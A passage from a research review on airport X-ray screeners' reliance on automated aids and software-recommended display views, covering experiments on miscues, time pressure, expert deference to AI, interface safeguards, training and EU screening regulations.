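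Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with 112 professional screeners, 99 of whom were included in the analysis. The screeners judged 534 colour images, 24% of which contained a bomb, gun or knife. An explosives detection aid drew a frame around 75% of the bombs and also produced 32 wrong alarms. In one group, all 32 were on harmless bags; in another, all were on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame; and a third group saw an equal mix of the two.

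Screeners missed more knives when the aid produced miscues. Every group had the same number of wrong alarms, so the difference came from where the frames appeared. The researchers had expected miscues to impair mainly the detection of knives, because guns are easier to spot.

In the miscue group, every flagged bag contained something prohibited, so a screener who rejected all of them would have been right each time. Presumably, the screeners who missed a knife looked inside the frame, found no explosive and cleared the bag. They correctly dismissed the explosives alert but still let the frame guide their search. An aid can therefore strongly influence where screeners look even when their compliance score is low.

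Earlier experiments had similar results. Huegli and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people mainly inspected the marked areas. They also cite a study by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) in which students looking for knives benefited from correct direct cues but missed most targets when the cue was in the wrong place. Radiologists who used similar aids to look for breast cancer also did worse with misplaced marks than with correct ones.

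A mark can also direct attention without claiming that anything is dangerous. Liu (2008), in *Improving the performance of airport luggage inspection*, marked regions solely because they stood out visually. Most threats lay in those regions, and people found more of them when they had to examine the regions carefully. Circling places where a person had already looked for more than a second did not significantly help. Unlike these circles, the visual marks could send people to places they had neglected. Some of the extra hits may reflect a greater readiness to reject bags, but the result suggests that such marks can change how people search.

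### Why advice about the view is different

Display recommendations are more like Liu's marks than like an alarm, but they also change the image itself. No published experiment has measured how screeners respond to them, so what follows is inferred from how display settings work and from the evidence on diagnostic aids.

After enough searches, a screener can learn that about one explosives alarm in ten is correct. Searches don't teach screeners how often "metal only" was a good choice, because they reveal what was in the bag but not which view would have shown it best. Acceptance closely matched accuracy in CASRA's study, but it may not do so for display settings. Screeners might instead judge the software by how clear its images look, which is a poor guide when the setting has hidden something.

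A bad view can also make it hard to tell that detail is missing. Woodell and colleagues show the same bag under two kinds of processing. In one image, the outline of a purse almost disappears and the keys lose nearly all their detail, but the loss is obvious only when the two images are side by side.

Donnelly and colleagues distinguish missed targets that the searcher never looked at from those the searcher looked at but did not recognise. A misplaced red frame mainly causes the first kind of miss, since a knife outside the frame is still just as visible. An unsuitable display setting can cause both, because a knife that has faded to pale grey attracts fewer glances and is harder to recognise when a screener does look at it.

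The display setting could change how people search. In experiments that Donnelly and colleagues review, people relied more on colour to guide where they looked when most objects in the target colours were targets than when many were harmless. A view that leaves only metal in colour might encourage screeners to go straight to the coloured parts. This would help them find a gun quickly, but they could miss explosives, which would not be coloured.

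A screener may also misread the software's choice of view as a hint about a bag's contents. Suppose the software picks "organic only" for 30% of bags with explosives and 10% of all other bags, and 2% of bags contain explosives. When the software picks that view, the probability of explosives rises from 2% to about 6%, and when it picks any other view, the probability falls to about 1.6%, so the recommendation is in effect a weak alarm. But if the software picks the view equally often for both kinds of bag, perhaps because it responds only to brightness, its choice gives no information about explosives. A screener who knows neither rate cannot tell which is the case.

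### When a screener relies too much on a view

Over-reliance on a view occurs when a screener stays in a poor recommended view and gives the wrong answer, but would have been right if they had been free to choose the view. The wrong answer can be a missed threat or a needless search, since a view might also make a harmless object look suspicious.

Staying in the recommended view is not a fault in itself, and an error made there is not always one either. If a screener who missed a knife would also have missed it with free use of the controls, the bag was too hard. To call a view poor, researchers need evidence beyond the mistake itself, or the definition would be circular. For example, they could show that other screeners who saw only that view did worse on the same bag than those who saw only the original.

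A screener can't judge the same bag twice with fresh eyes, so researchers would have to estimate the comparison from similar groups. Suppose that two groups each make 200 judgements of threat bags for which the recommended view is known to be poor. One group chooses its own views and gets 160 right. The other starts in the recommended view:

| Group that starts in the recommended view | Judgements | Right | Wrong |
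|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in that view | 120 | 66 | 54 |
| Switches to another view | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| Total | 200 | 130 | 70 |

The recommendation led to an estimated 30 of this group's 54 errors in the poor view. The group that chose freely got 20% of its judgements wrong, and at that rate 24 of the 120 judgements in the poor view would have been wrong anyway. This estimate assumes that the bags on which people stayed in the recommended view were as hard as the rest. If screeners tend to switch when a bag looks difficult, the bags they leave in that view will be easier than average, and 30 will be too low.

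Trust, as measured by questionnaires, is distinct from how often people follow an aid's advice. Chavaillaz and colleagues asked people to rate 12 statements such as "The system is reliable" from 1 to 7. Screeners gave the aid an average of 4.3 and students 4.0, but the difference was not reliable. Students who gave higher ratings tended to accept more alarms (a correlation of 0.56), but among screeners the correlation was −0.06. That figure is based on only 12 screeners, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the result doesn't show that trust and behaviour are unrelated. Huegli and colleagues also note that the two do not always correlate strongly.

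Screeners' trust in display recommendations may not match how they use them. A screener who thinks little of the software may still stay in its recommended view because switching takes a second or two and there is a queue. Another may trust the software but check the original image out of habit. The second screener would score as more reliant on a questionnaire, although only the first is likely to miss a threat that the recommended view has hidden.

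## What time pressure does to reliance

Screeners under time pressure may rely more on automated advice because they have no time to check it. They may instead search less and use the advice no better than before, or both could happen at once. Relying more on the advice would protect the performance of screeners whose aid is very accurate and harm that of screeners whose aid is poor, while searching less would harm nearly everyone's performance.

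To tell the two apart, researchers usually check whether a time limit does less harm to people who have an aid. That comparison can mislead. Suppose a person takes the aid's answer for a share w of the bags and trusts their own judgement for the rest. If the aid is right with probability A and the person with probability U, the share of correct answers is

wA + (1 − w)U

Suppose the aid is right on 95% of bags, and the person alone is right on 90% with plenty of time and 80% in a hurry. If the person follows the aid on half the bags (w = 0.5) in both conditions, time pressure lowers accuracy from 92.5% to 87.5%. That is half the loss the person would have alone, even though reliance hasn't changed. To stay at 92.5%, the person would have to follow the aid on 83% of bags. So a smaller loss with an aid doesn't prove that people rely on it more under time pressure, but no loss at all is fairly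 good evidence that they do.

### Evidence that hurried people follow an aid more

The best-known support for the idea that time pressure increases reliance comes from Rice and Keller (2009), who gave people a highly reliable diagnostic aid. Tunstall and Rice (2013) summarise the results in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*. People with enough time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while those under time pressure tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better.

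A companion experiment varied the quality of the aid as well. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task. Those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made performance worse when the aid was unreliable. The improvement is stronger evidence of increased reliance, because hurry would be expected to hurt people with a poor aid even if they relied on it no more than usual.

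People who get used to complying with an aid under time pressure can keep doing so after the pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), a follow-up from the same group, 72 students used a 95% reliable aid in two sessions. Students who had to work fast in the first session went on complying in the second, even when they had time to overrule the aid. This helped them because the aid was so reliable. The same habit formed with a worse aid would presumably hurt performance in quieter periods too.

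Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less with easy targets than with difficult ones. Someone who can spot the target at a glance gains little by deferring to software. Another paper by Tunstall, Rice and colleagues (2014) with nearly the same title, *Time pressure has limited benefits for human-automation performance*, may well report the same work, so it is safer not to count it as a second result.

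### Five seconds or ten for each bag

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found a different result with X-ray images of luggage. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, they randomly assigned novices to have 5 or 10 seconds per bag. They analysed data from 45 people, after excluding three from the five-second group who had stopped answering or had answered without looking at the image. Each participant judged 240 greyscale images, half of them with a diagnostic aid. Half of the images contained a gun or knife.

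The whole image appeared for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. Participants used the mouse to move a small window that uncovered about 6% of the image at a time, so the researchers could record how much of each bag a participant searched. Before each image, the aid showed a red circle for a threat or a green one for no threat, and a frame of the same colour then surrounded the image. The aid never marked where a threat might be. It was right on 85% of images, with eight false alarms and one miss in each block of 60.

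Participants given 10 seconds per bag judged 90.4% of bags correctly, and those given 5 seconds judged 83.7% correctly. Sensitivity, measured as d<sub>a</sub>, was 2.81 in the 10-second group and 1.96 in the 5-second group. These figures average the trials with and without the aid. The 5-second group's miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher, but its false alarm rate was only 4.0 points higher. Running out of time counted as passing the bag, which may explain part of that imbalance.

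The aid did not help participants, who judged 86.3% of bags correctly with it and 88.3% without it, though their sensitivity did not differ reliably. They rejected bags more readily with the aid, as one might expect when most of its errors are false alarms.

Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that hurried participants relied more on the aid. On every measure, the shorter time limit had a similar effect with and without it. However, accuracy was a poor test of reliance, because the aid was right on 85% of bags and hurried participants were right on about 84%. Someone could have given the aid's answers instead of their own and scored almost the same.

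The response criterion is more informative, because the aid leaned much further towards rejecting bags than hurried participants did. If hurried participants had copied the aid more than the slower group did, it should have shifted their criterion more. It did not reliably do so, but with 21 hurried participants and 24 slower ones, the experiment could have missed a modest increase in dependence.

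### Why following the aid more might have paid off

The aid alone had a sensitivity of 2.59, which was lower than that of participants with 10 seconds but clearly higher than that of participants with 5, so the 5-second group had more reason to defer to it. The next table shows how different rules would have performed on 200 threat bags and 200 harmless ones. The participants' rates are calculated from the reported averages, and the last row assumes that the aid and the participants made errors independently.

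| Who decides | Threats caught | Harmless bags rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with 10 seconds | 189 | 27 | 90% |
| Participants with 5 seconds | 170 | 35 | 84% |
| The aid alone | 193 | 53 | 85% |
| Both: reject only if the aid and a hurried participant agree | 164 | 9 | 89% |

Hurried participants could have followed the aid more in at least two ways, with quite different results. If they had obeyed it every time, they would have missed 7 threats instead of 30, but made 18 more needless searches. A security manager would probably accept that trade, although overall accuracy would hardly change. If they had instead passed every bag the aid cleared and used their 5 seconds on the rest, they would have rejected far fewer harmless bags but missed a few more threats.

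The researchers warned participants that the aid could miss threats and raise false alarms, but did not tell them after each bag whether it had been right. Participants received their own scores only at the end of each block, so they could not easily learn that a green signal was correct 96% of the time and a red one 78%.

Rieger and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ from those of Rice's group. The earlier studies used much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy, and its aid was only moderately reliable. They add that it was sensible not to depend too much on the aid, which is true of the participants with 10 seconds but less clearly of those with 5.

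### What hurried people leave unsearched

Mouse recordings showed that participants uncovered more of a harmless bag than of a dangerous one, because they could stop once they had found a weapon. The difference was 22.7% of the image with 10 seconds and 16.8% with 5 seconds. Participants with 5 seconds searched about 30% faster, but this did not make up for having half the time, so they cleared bags after seeing less of them.

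The aid affected inspection similarly at both speeds, with no measurable increase under time pressure. When participants had the aid, the difference in how much they uncovered of harmless and dangerous bags shrank from 22% to 18% of the image, because they stopped searching harmless bags sooner. The aid had given most of those bags a green signal. One participant cleared bags without uncovering any of the image whenever the aid was on.

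McCarley (2009), whose experiment Rieger and colleagues cite, tracked people's eyes in a simulated baggage task and asked them to favour either speed or accuracy. Those who favoured speed looked at fewer points, and at each more briefly. They more often failed to look directly at the target, and they detected fewer of the targets they had not looked at directly. When they did look directly at a target, they recognised it about as often as people who favoured accuracy. The extra misses therefore came mainly from targets people never looked at directly, so a recommended view that makes a knife less eye-catching could be especially risky for someone in a hurry.

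Participants under time pressure in the 2021 experiment did rely more on where threats usually appeared. In each half of the session, 70% of the threats were in the same quarter of the image. Participants with 10 seconds found threats equally well inside and outside that quarter, but those with 5 seconds found 4.8 percentage points fewer outside it. A display setting that leaves only one material in colour might create a similar expectation about where to look, but nobody seems to have tested whether time pressure would strengthen it.

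### Earlier and later advice

The timing of the advice may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave participants 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each luggage image. Participants had a highly reliable aid, a less reliable aid or no aid. In one experiment, the advice came before participants inspected the image, and time pressure lowered performance with or without an aid. In the other, the advice came after they inspected the image but before their final decision, and time pressure lowered performance only for those without an aid.

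Late advice may help because hurried people have already formed their own opinion and can use the advice to correct it. Early advice may instead lead them to stop looking. The early-advice experiment is closer to how software that chooses the opening view works, because that software acts before the screener has seen anything.

Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either luggage experiment, unlike in the work by Rice's group. People using the aid also mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, even when it was highly reliable.

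In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support in a Visual Search Task*, Rieger and Manzey (2024) had participants look for letters in a simulated medical image. Those without an aid became less sensitive under time pressure, but those with a highly reliable aid did not. Participants searched less when hurried and when they had the aid. The researchers take this as a sign that people followed the advice without thoroughly checking it.

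By the arithmetic at the start of this section, a loss that disappears suggests that participants relied somewhat more on the aid under time pressure. But "no reliable loss" doesn't rule out a small loss, and a constant level of reliance on a very good aid could shrink the loss until it was hard to detect. Participants could have relied on this aid even more, since their sensitivity when using it was always lower than that of the aid alone, with or without time pressure.

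All of these aids indicated whether a target was present. Tatasciore and Loft studied advice about which option to choose, which is closer to a display recommendation. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject software's choice of uninhabited vehicle for a mission. They used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds, and showing them more of the software's reasoning did not eliminate the drop in accuracy. Such a drop can come from accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice, so it does not by itself show over-reliance. But it suggests that people need time to judge a recommendation, even one that comes with an explanation.

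### Pointing at part of the image for a few seconds

Liechty's doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (2019), tested an aid that showed participants where to look but didn't advise them whether to stop the bag. In this condition, a yellow circle appeared on every luggage image, whether or not the bag held a knife. Participants knew that the circle marked the most likely place for a weapon and did not mean that there was one. In another condition, a red frame meant they should stop the bag and a green frame meant they should let it pass. Both aids were right 90% of the time.

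Each image stayed on screen for between a quarter of a second and 3 seconds. Both aids improved sensitivity, and the size of the gain did not depend noticeably on viewing time. The data were about 12 times more likely if the gain was constant than if it varied. If people had relied more on advice when they had less time to look, the gain should have been largest for the shortest views. In a second experiment with aids that were right only 60% of the time, the benefit disappeared.

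This is some of the most relevant evidence for display recommendations, because the circle influenced where people searched but they still made the decision themselves. However, Liechty limited how long people could see the image, not how quickly they had to answer. Unlike a screener with a queue, participants could not look longer at one bag and make up the time on the next.

### Experts with a countdown

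Most of these experiments used students or other novices. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with estimates from an AI system that was highly accurate on only about half of them. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

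The AI made the experts more accurate overall. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it.

But experts sometimes switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that matched the AI's. This happened in 38 of 560 aided estimates, or about 7%. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold used for one type of DNA test. The switches were equally frequent with and without the countdown (19 of 280 estimates in each case), but a sample of this size could easily hide a difference of four percentage points.

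The errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, when they averaged 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the problem more severe. That may be right, but each average is based on 19 cases, and the errors varied widely. The standard error of the difference is about six points, so a gap of eight could be due to chance.

They also measured how far each expert's second estimate had moved from the first, relative to the advice. With I for the first estimate, F for the final one and A for the AI's, the score is

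|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

The reliance score is 0 for an expert who keeps their first estimate and 1 for one who adopts the AI's. The average rose from 0.48 without a countdown to 0.54 with one, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

But a higher score does not necessarily mean that the AI had more influence. An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60%, and then says 30% has moved away from the advice but still scores 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. If time pressure makes estimates more erratic, the average score can rise even if the AI has no more influence on them. Some of the 38 overturned answers may also be ordinary changes of mind, since nobody judged the images a second time without the AI.

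In a separate analysis that takes the direction of the change into account, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This is consistent with somewhat greater reliance on the AI under time pressure, but Rosbach and colleagues fitted the two conditions separately, which does not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

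### Time for one view or two

A time limit could affect how people use advice by causing stress or by leaving too little time to check it. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) studied stress without a tight time limit in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*. They recruited 80 participants, most of them active-duty military, and put some through a standard procedure that raised their anxiety and stress hormones. Participants then predicted the next number in a pattern, saw an AI partner's answer and made a final choice.

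Overall, stressed participants switched from their own answer to the AI's no more often than the others did. Across the whole sample, people took longer to reject the AI's answer than to accept it, so lack of time is a plausible cause of the extra reliance that some experiments found.

Time pressure could matter even more with display settings, because the screener has to spend some of the available time looking at a second image. Suppose, using invented times, that a screener needs 3.5 seconds to inspect the recommended view and 2.5 seconds to switch to the original image and check it, or 6 seconds in total. A 10-second limit leaves enough time for both views, but a 5-second limit doesn't, so the decision then depends entirely on the view the software opened with.

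Now suppose that for 100 bags with a knife, the software opens with a view that partly hides it. The screener finds 40% of the knives in that view and 80% after also checking the original, and wants to check the original for half of the bags. With 10 seconds per bag, the screener finds 60 knives:

50 × 0.40 + 50 × 0.80 = 60

With 5 seconds, the screener never gets to the original and finds 40. The screener's trust in the software and wish to check are the same in both cases. But someone who measured only how often the screener stayed in the recommended view would see it double, from 50% to 100%, and might conclude that time pressure had made the screener more trusting.

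If the software's opening view is good, the same limit may do little harm, because a hurried screener would rarely need the second look they lose. The harm from time pressure therefore depends on the quality of that opening view, much as it depended on the quality of the aid in the drone experiment.

The example is too simple because it has a sharp cut-off at 6 seconds. A screener who knows that time is short can leave the first view early or search both views faster. Hurried participants in the 2021 luggage experiment searched about 30% faster than the others but missed more threats. At that pace, a 6-second search would take 4.6 seconds. Whether it is better to search two views quickly or one carefully probably depends on the bag, and no experiment with display settings has compared the two.

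Real checkpoints also seldom cut the image off after 5 seconds. Time pressure there comes from the flow of bags, so short looks at some bags have to make up for a long look at another. At the average of 3.8 seconds that Buser and colleagues measured, 100 bags take 380 seconds, and the time left for second views depends heavily on how long the first one takes:

| Time spent on each first view | Time left over 100 bags | Bags that can get a second view |
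|---|---|---|
| 3.0 seconds | 80 seconds | 32 |
| 3.5 seconds | 30 seconds | 12 |
| 3.7 seconds | 10 seconds | 4 |

If an unfamiliar setting took an extra half-second to read, second views would fall from 32 to 12. The screener could still choose which 12 bags to check, and would presumably pick those that looked suspicious. Choosing this way works badly when the first view hides what would have raised suspicion.

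In experiments with 695 participants, Godwin and colleagues found that people who could rotate and zoom into simulated baggage images were more accurate than people who saw two fixed views, but took longer. A time limit could reduce that gain in accuracy. The result concerns rotating and zooming, so it is weak evidence about whether changing the colour or contrast is worth the same delay.

### How far this applies to screeners using a recommended view

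No published experiment appears to have measured whether time pressure makes screeners rely more on a recommended display setting. Recent work on X-ray screening still concentrates on alarms. For example, *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested several alarm formats on 18 students. Everyone had 9 seconds per image, so the experiment could not show the effect of a shorter limit. In one format, the system dimmed and hid images that it judged safe, which changes the display but only to convey its verdict on the bag.

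The time limits in the experiments are a poor guide to what would hurry professionals. A five-second limit put pressure on novices who had to uncover the image with a mouse, but working screeners take less than five seconds on average. To put a trained screener under comparable pressure, researchers would need to measure how long that person normally takes and set a shorter limit.

Experience may also reduce reliance. The pathology experiment grouped participants into four levels of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and each higher level was associated with a score 0.06 lower on the measure of movement towards the AI. Other things being equal, the most experienced group would score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced, although the score has the flaw described above. This pattern may not hold for experienced screeners. They know the original image very well, which should help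 them notice an odd view, but many of them rarely change the display.

Threats were also far more common in the experiments than at a checkpoint. Half of the bags in the 2021 study contained one, and a red signal was right 78% of the time. If only 2% of bags contained threats, it would be right about 7% of the time. Rare threats also make people more willing to pass a bag, as time pressure did in the 2021 study. The two effects could add up at a busy checkpoint, but none of these experiments tested rare threats and time pressure together.

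The largest difference between the aids in these studies and display recommendations is that the aids gave an answer. A hurried person can follow a red or green light without examining the image, as the participant who cleared bags without uncovering them did. A recommended display setting doesn't indicate whether to clear the bag, so the results on how often hurried people accept an aid's answer probably don't carry over well to recommended views.

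The results on searching should carry over better to display recommendations. People in a hurry covered less of the image and stopped sooner even without an aid, so the effect doesn't depend on an alarm. A screener who views a bag in "metal only" with a queue waiting is also likely to search that image less thoroughly and to have less time to check another view.

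## Interfaces, training and tests for appropriate reliance

A screener who can quickly return to the original image is less likely to miss what a recommended view hides, but every extra look leaves less time for other bags. At the average pace, 100 bags take 380 seconds. The table estimates how six safeguards would change that time if software recommended a display setting for 40 of the bags and if switching to a second view and checking it took 2.5 seconds. These inputs and the assumed use of each safeguard are invented for the calculation.

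| Safeguard | Assumed use | Effect on 380 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Show the original first, then the recommended view | Both views for all 40 bags | 100 seconds more (26%) |
| Show both views side by side | Both views for all 40 bags, saving half a second of switching on each | 80 seconds more (21%) |
| Return to the original with one key | 12 returns, each a second faster than through a menu | 12 seconds less than with the menu |
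| Mark what the view hides | A glance of 0.3 seconds at the mark on 40 bags | 12 seconds more (3%) |
| Withhold uncertain recommendations | 10 of the 40 bags show only the original | No extra time, and up to 25 seconds less if screeners would have checked both views |
| Allow more time on flagged bags | 5 extra seconds for 12 bags | 60 seconds more (16%) |

### Judging the original image first

Showing the original first guarantees at least one look at the version trained screeners read best. This takes less time if the recommended view opens only when the screener presses a highlighted button. A screener who opened it for only 12 bags would spend 30 extra seconds instead of 100, but would probably open it only when the original already looked suspicious.

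In a stricter design, people must record a provisional decision before they see any advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with a diagnostic aid and 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An AI system estimated the likelihood of every finding and marked those it rated at 60% or more with a red triangle.

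Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight saw it only after giving their own answers, which they could then change. A finding counted as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 experts had reported it, and the researchers deliberately chose many images on which the panel had disagreed.

| Result | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a provisional answer |
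|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists accepted | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers overall | 91% | 90% |
| Correct on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The radiologists who saw the AI first followed it more, whether it was right or wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. With groups this small, most of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. The difference in accepted flags was significant only by the study's lenient threshold (p = 0.07, against 0.10) and came mainly from findings that did not threaten the animal's life.

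Radiologists who had already answered revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The AI alone was right 94% of the time, more often than either group, so they rejected much useful advice as well as bad advice.

Radiologists in both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although the researchers had expected the extra step to slow people down. Individual times varied so widely that the study could have missed a difference of more than a minute. Screeners have far less time per image, and taking half a second to record a provisional answer would add 13% to a 3.8-second inspection.

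Earlier experiments in which members of the public answered before seeing advice had mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found slightly better predictions, an earlier study by Fogliato's group found no difference, and Buçinca and colleagues found less reliance on wrong advice. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, advice given after the search protected people under time pressure better than advice given before it.

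A recommended display setting gives the screener a second image to search, and a screener who has already formally cleared the bag may only glance at it. Showing the original image first without asking for a decision might therefore keep more of the benefit of a good recommendation, though this is a guess based on the radiologists' reluctance to revise their decisions.

### Comparing, undoing and marking

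With side-by-side views, the screener does not have to remember one image while looking at the other. They also make lost detail easier to notice, such as the purse that nearly vanished in one of Woodell's images. But on a single monitor each image gets half the space, which could make a thin blade or wire harder to see. The Zurich test of greyscale and colour supports adding a second view mainly as protection against a poor first one.

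A single key for undoing display settings provides the same protection with less effort. It should always restore the original image rather than the previous setting, so that a screener who has tried three functions doesn't have to count presses. The key helps only if something prompts the screener to press it.

Marking what a view hides could provide that prompt. Software can compare the altered image with the original point by point and outline what has faded, such as a dense organic block in the "metal only" view. It does not have to judge whether the block is dangerous. Almost every bag contains organic material, though, and screeners would soon ignore outlines around all of it. Outlining only large, dense blocks would help, but the outlines would then start to work like explosives alarms and could draw attention away from a knife elsewhere in the bag, as misplaced alarm frames do.

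### Uncertain recommendations and extra time

Software that withholds uncertain recommendations needs a cut-off, and the radiology study shows how a cut-off can mislead by exaggerating a small difference in the AI's confidence. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported the finding 20% of the time when the likelihood shown was 55 to 59%, and 48% of the time when it was 60 to 65%, where the red triangle appeared. The increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%, among radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's output.

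A machine that changes the opening view whenever confidence passes 60% would have a similar problem, because the screen would look the same at 61% as at 99%. It could instead open the recommended view only when confidence is high, and offer a button when confidence is moderate. Unlike the other safeguards, withholding recommendations may leave screeners without help on the bags where they most want it, because the software is likely to be least certain about unusual bags.

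Giving screeners more time is the most direct remedy for hurried inspection. Airports could reserve the extra time for bags where the recommended view hides a lot or the software's confidence is low. If the 60 seconds in the table avoided one two-minute hand search, the checkpoint would save time overall.

Designers can also slow people down by giving advice only on request or making them wait for it. Fogliato and colleagues report that such methods improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but took more time. They also suggest asking radiologists for a written reason when they reject advice on a critical finding. At a checkpoint, writing a reason would take longer than the inspection, so this requirement would suit only a few bags.

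### Training with the display functions

Training can give screeners feedback about display settings that they don't get at a checkpoint. Trainers know what is in each practice bag, so when a trainee clears a bag in "metal only", they can switch to the original image and show the explosive that had turned pale grey. Repeating this with guns, knives and bombs would teach trainees what each setting hides. Beginners could also copy the structured sequences that Swann and colleagues observed experts using, which could work better than trial and error. Trainees would also need to practise at checkpoint speed, because screeners won't use a sequence that takes eight seconds when there is a queue.

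European certification tests could already cover these skills. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) requires people who operate X-ray and explosive detection equipment to take a standardised image interpretation test at first certification and at recertification. The rule has applied since 1 January 2026. The test must use images of varying difficulty and cover every category of prohibited article relevant to the job. The regulation does not mention display settings, so a national authority could include bag images that first appear in a poor view, but it does not have to.

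### What projected threats could reveal

Researchers can use threat image projection, which inserts stored pictures of threats into images of passengers' bags, to study reliance during real work. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that at many airports under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a set minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

An airport could compare hit rates with and without the software's recommendations if the software randomly left some bags in the original image and the machine also recorded the opening view, every switch and the view on screen at the moment of decision. At a projection rate of 4%, the 436,512 images in the study by Buser and colleagues would include about 17,000 projected threats, a large sample for this comparison.

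Threat image projection has to insert the image of a threat, such as a gun, into the scan before the software chooses a view. Otherwise the software would choose a view for a bag without a gun, and the screener would then look for a gun in that view. A real gun would be in the scan from the start and might lead the software to choose a different view.

Even then, hit rates on projected threats probably overstate how often screeners detect real ones, because some projections are too obvious. Screeners found 88% of projected threats in the airport sample that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. Raters saw an artefact or an unrealistic scenario in 65% of projections onto loose items in trays but 8% of projections into bags, so a study of display settings should project threats into bags. Projection also doesn't count false alarms.

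An airport could not responsibly show screeners deliberately poor views of passengers' bags, because a bag might contain a real weapon. Stored images of complete bags would avoid that risk. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe a form of projection that combines the threat and the bag in advance, so staff can check each image for faults. It works only where screeners cannot see the physical bag, such as in a remote screening room. Adding stored images of harmless bags would also let staff count false alarms.

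### Screeners who see only some of the bags

Software may soon decide which bags a screener sees. In *Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image Interpretation*, Simpson writes that AI already resolves most routine screening decisions in many environments. She describes a job with long quiet periods, in which screeners decide only when the system is uncertain. Simpson directs training at Smiths Detection, which sells scanners, detection software and training. Her article promotes a company white paper and gives no figures.

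Her account draws on trials with the University of Exeter. Smiths Detection describes a partnership that began in 2024 and studies how screeners search and how AI may change their decisions. One pilot used cognitive tests to look for candidates likely to do well in training, but the company's announcement doesn't include results. The claim that the work has changed psychologically is plausible, but so far the only support for it is the manufacturer's description.

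The evidence that the software exists is firmer. *Smiths Detection Secures ECAC Certification for AI-Driven Cabin Baggage Screening*, a company announcement reposted by World Border Congress, promises "true alarm-only viewing" on one of the firm's CT scanners. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which coordinates equipment testing in Europe, includes both that scanner and software from another developer, SeeTrue, in its July 2026 list of systems that detect prohibited items (ECAC, 2026). The list does not show how many airports use either product.

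Display recommendations would then matter for fewer but harder bags. If software cleared 70 of 100 bags, the same 380 seconds would allow almost 13 seconds for each of the other 30, enough for two views. An airport might instead employ fewer screeners. The remaining screeners would see fewer ordinary bags, so they could lose some of the familiarity that helps them notice when a view looks wrong. Display settings also can't help screeners find a threat in a bag that software has already cleared.

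### What European rules require of the screener

European aviation security law allows software to replace the screener on some machines but not others. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), a screener must view every cabin baggage image from ordinary X-ray equipment. Images from explosive detection systems, which raise their own alarms for explosives, may go to a screener or to approved software that detects prohibited items. The earlier wording in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) allowed software to replace the screener on both types of machine.

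Neither the 2025 regulation nor the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) changes the viewing rule, so the 2023 wording is probably still in force.

The 2023 regulation also limits how far screeners may rely on their own judgement when an alarm sounds:

| Source of the alarm | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Software that detects prohibited items | The alarm must be resolved to the screener's satisfaction |
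| Explosive detection system, in general | Staff must screen the bag again by an additional method |
| Explosive detection system installed before 1 July 2023 and used without the software | The screener may resolve the alarm, but staff must use an additional method if an article remains unclear |

On newer explosive detection systems, screeners are not allowed to dismiss an explosives alarm after looking at the image. This rule removes a decision that screeners often got wrong in CASRA's experiment.

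A display recommendation raises no alarm, so none of these duties applies to it. The European Commission requires the screener to view "each image" but does not specify which version. A machine that first displayed every bag in "metal only" view might therefore satisfy the published wording as long as someone looked at the screen. Staff must reject or rescreen a bag if the screener can't tell whether it contains a prohibited article, but if the view hides an explosive, the screener may have no doubts about the bag.

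The public rules alone do not establish whether a manufacturer must show the original image. The detailed equipment standards might specify this. They are in a separate Commission decision, C(2015) 8005. Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, records that the Commission has classified some measures in an amendment to that decision.

### An experiment on recommended views under time pressure

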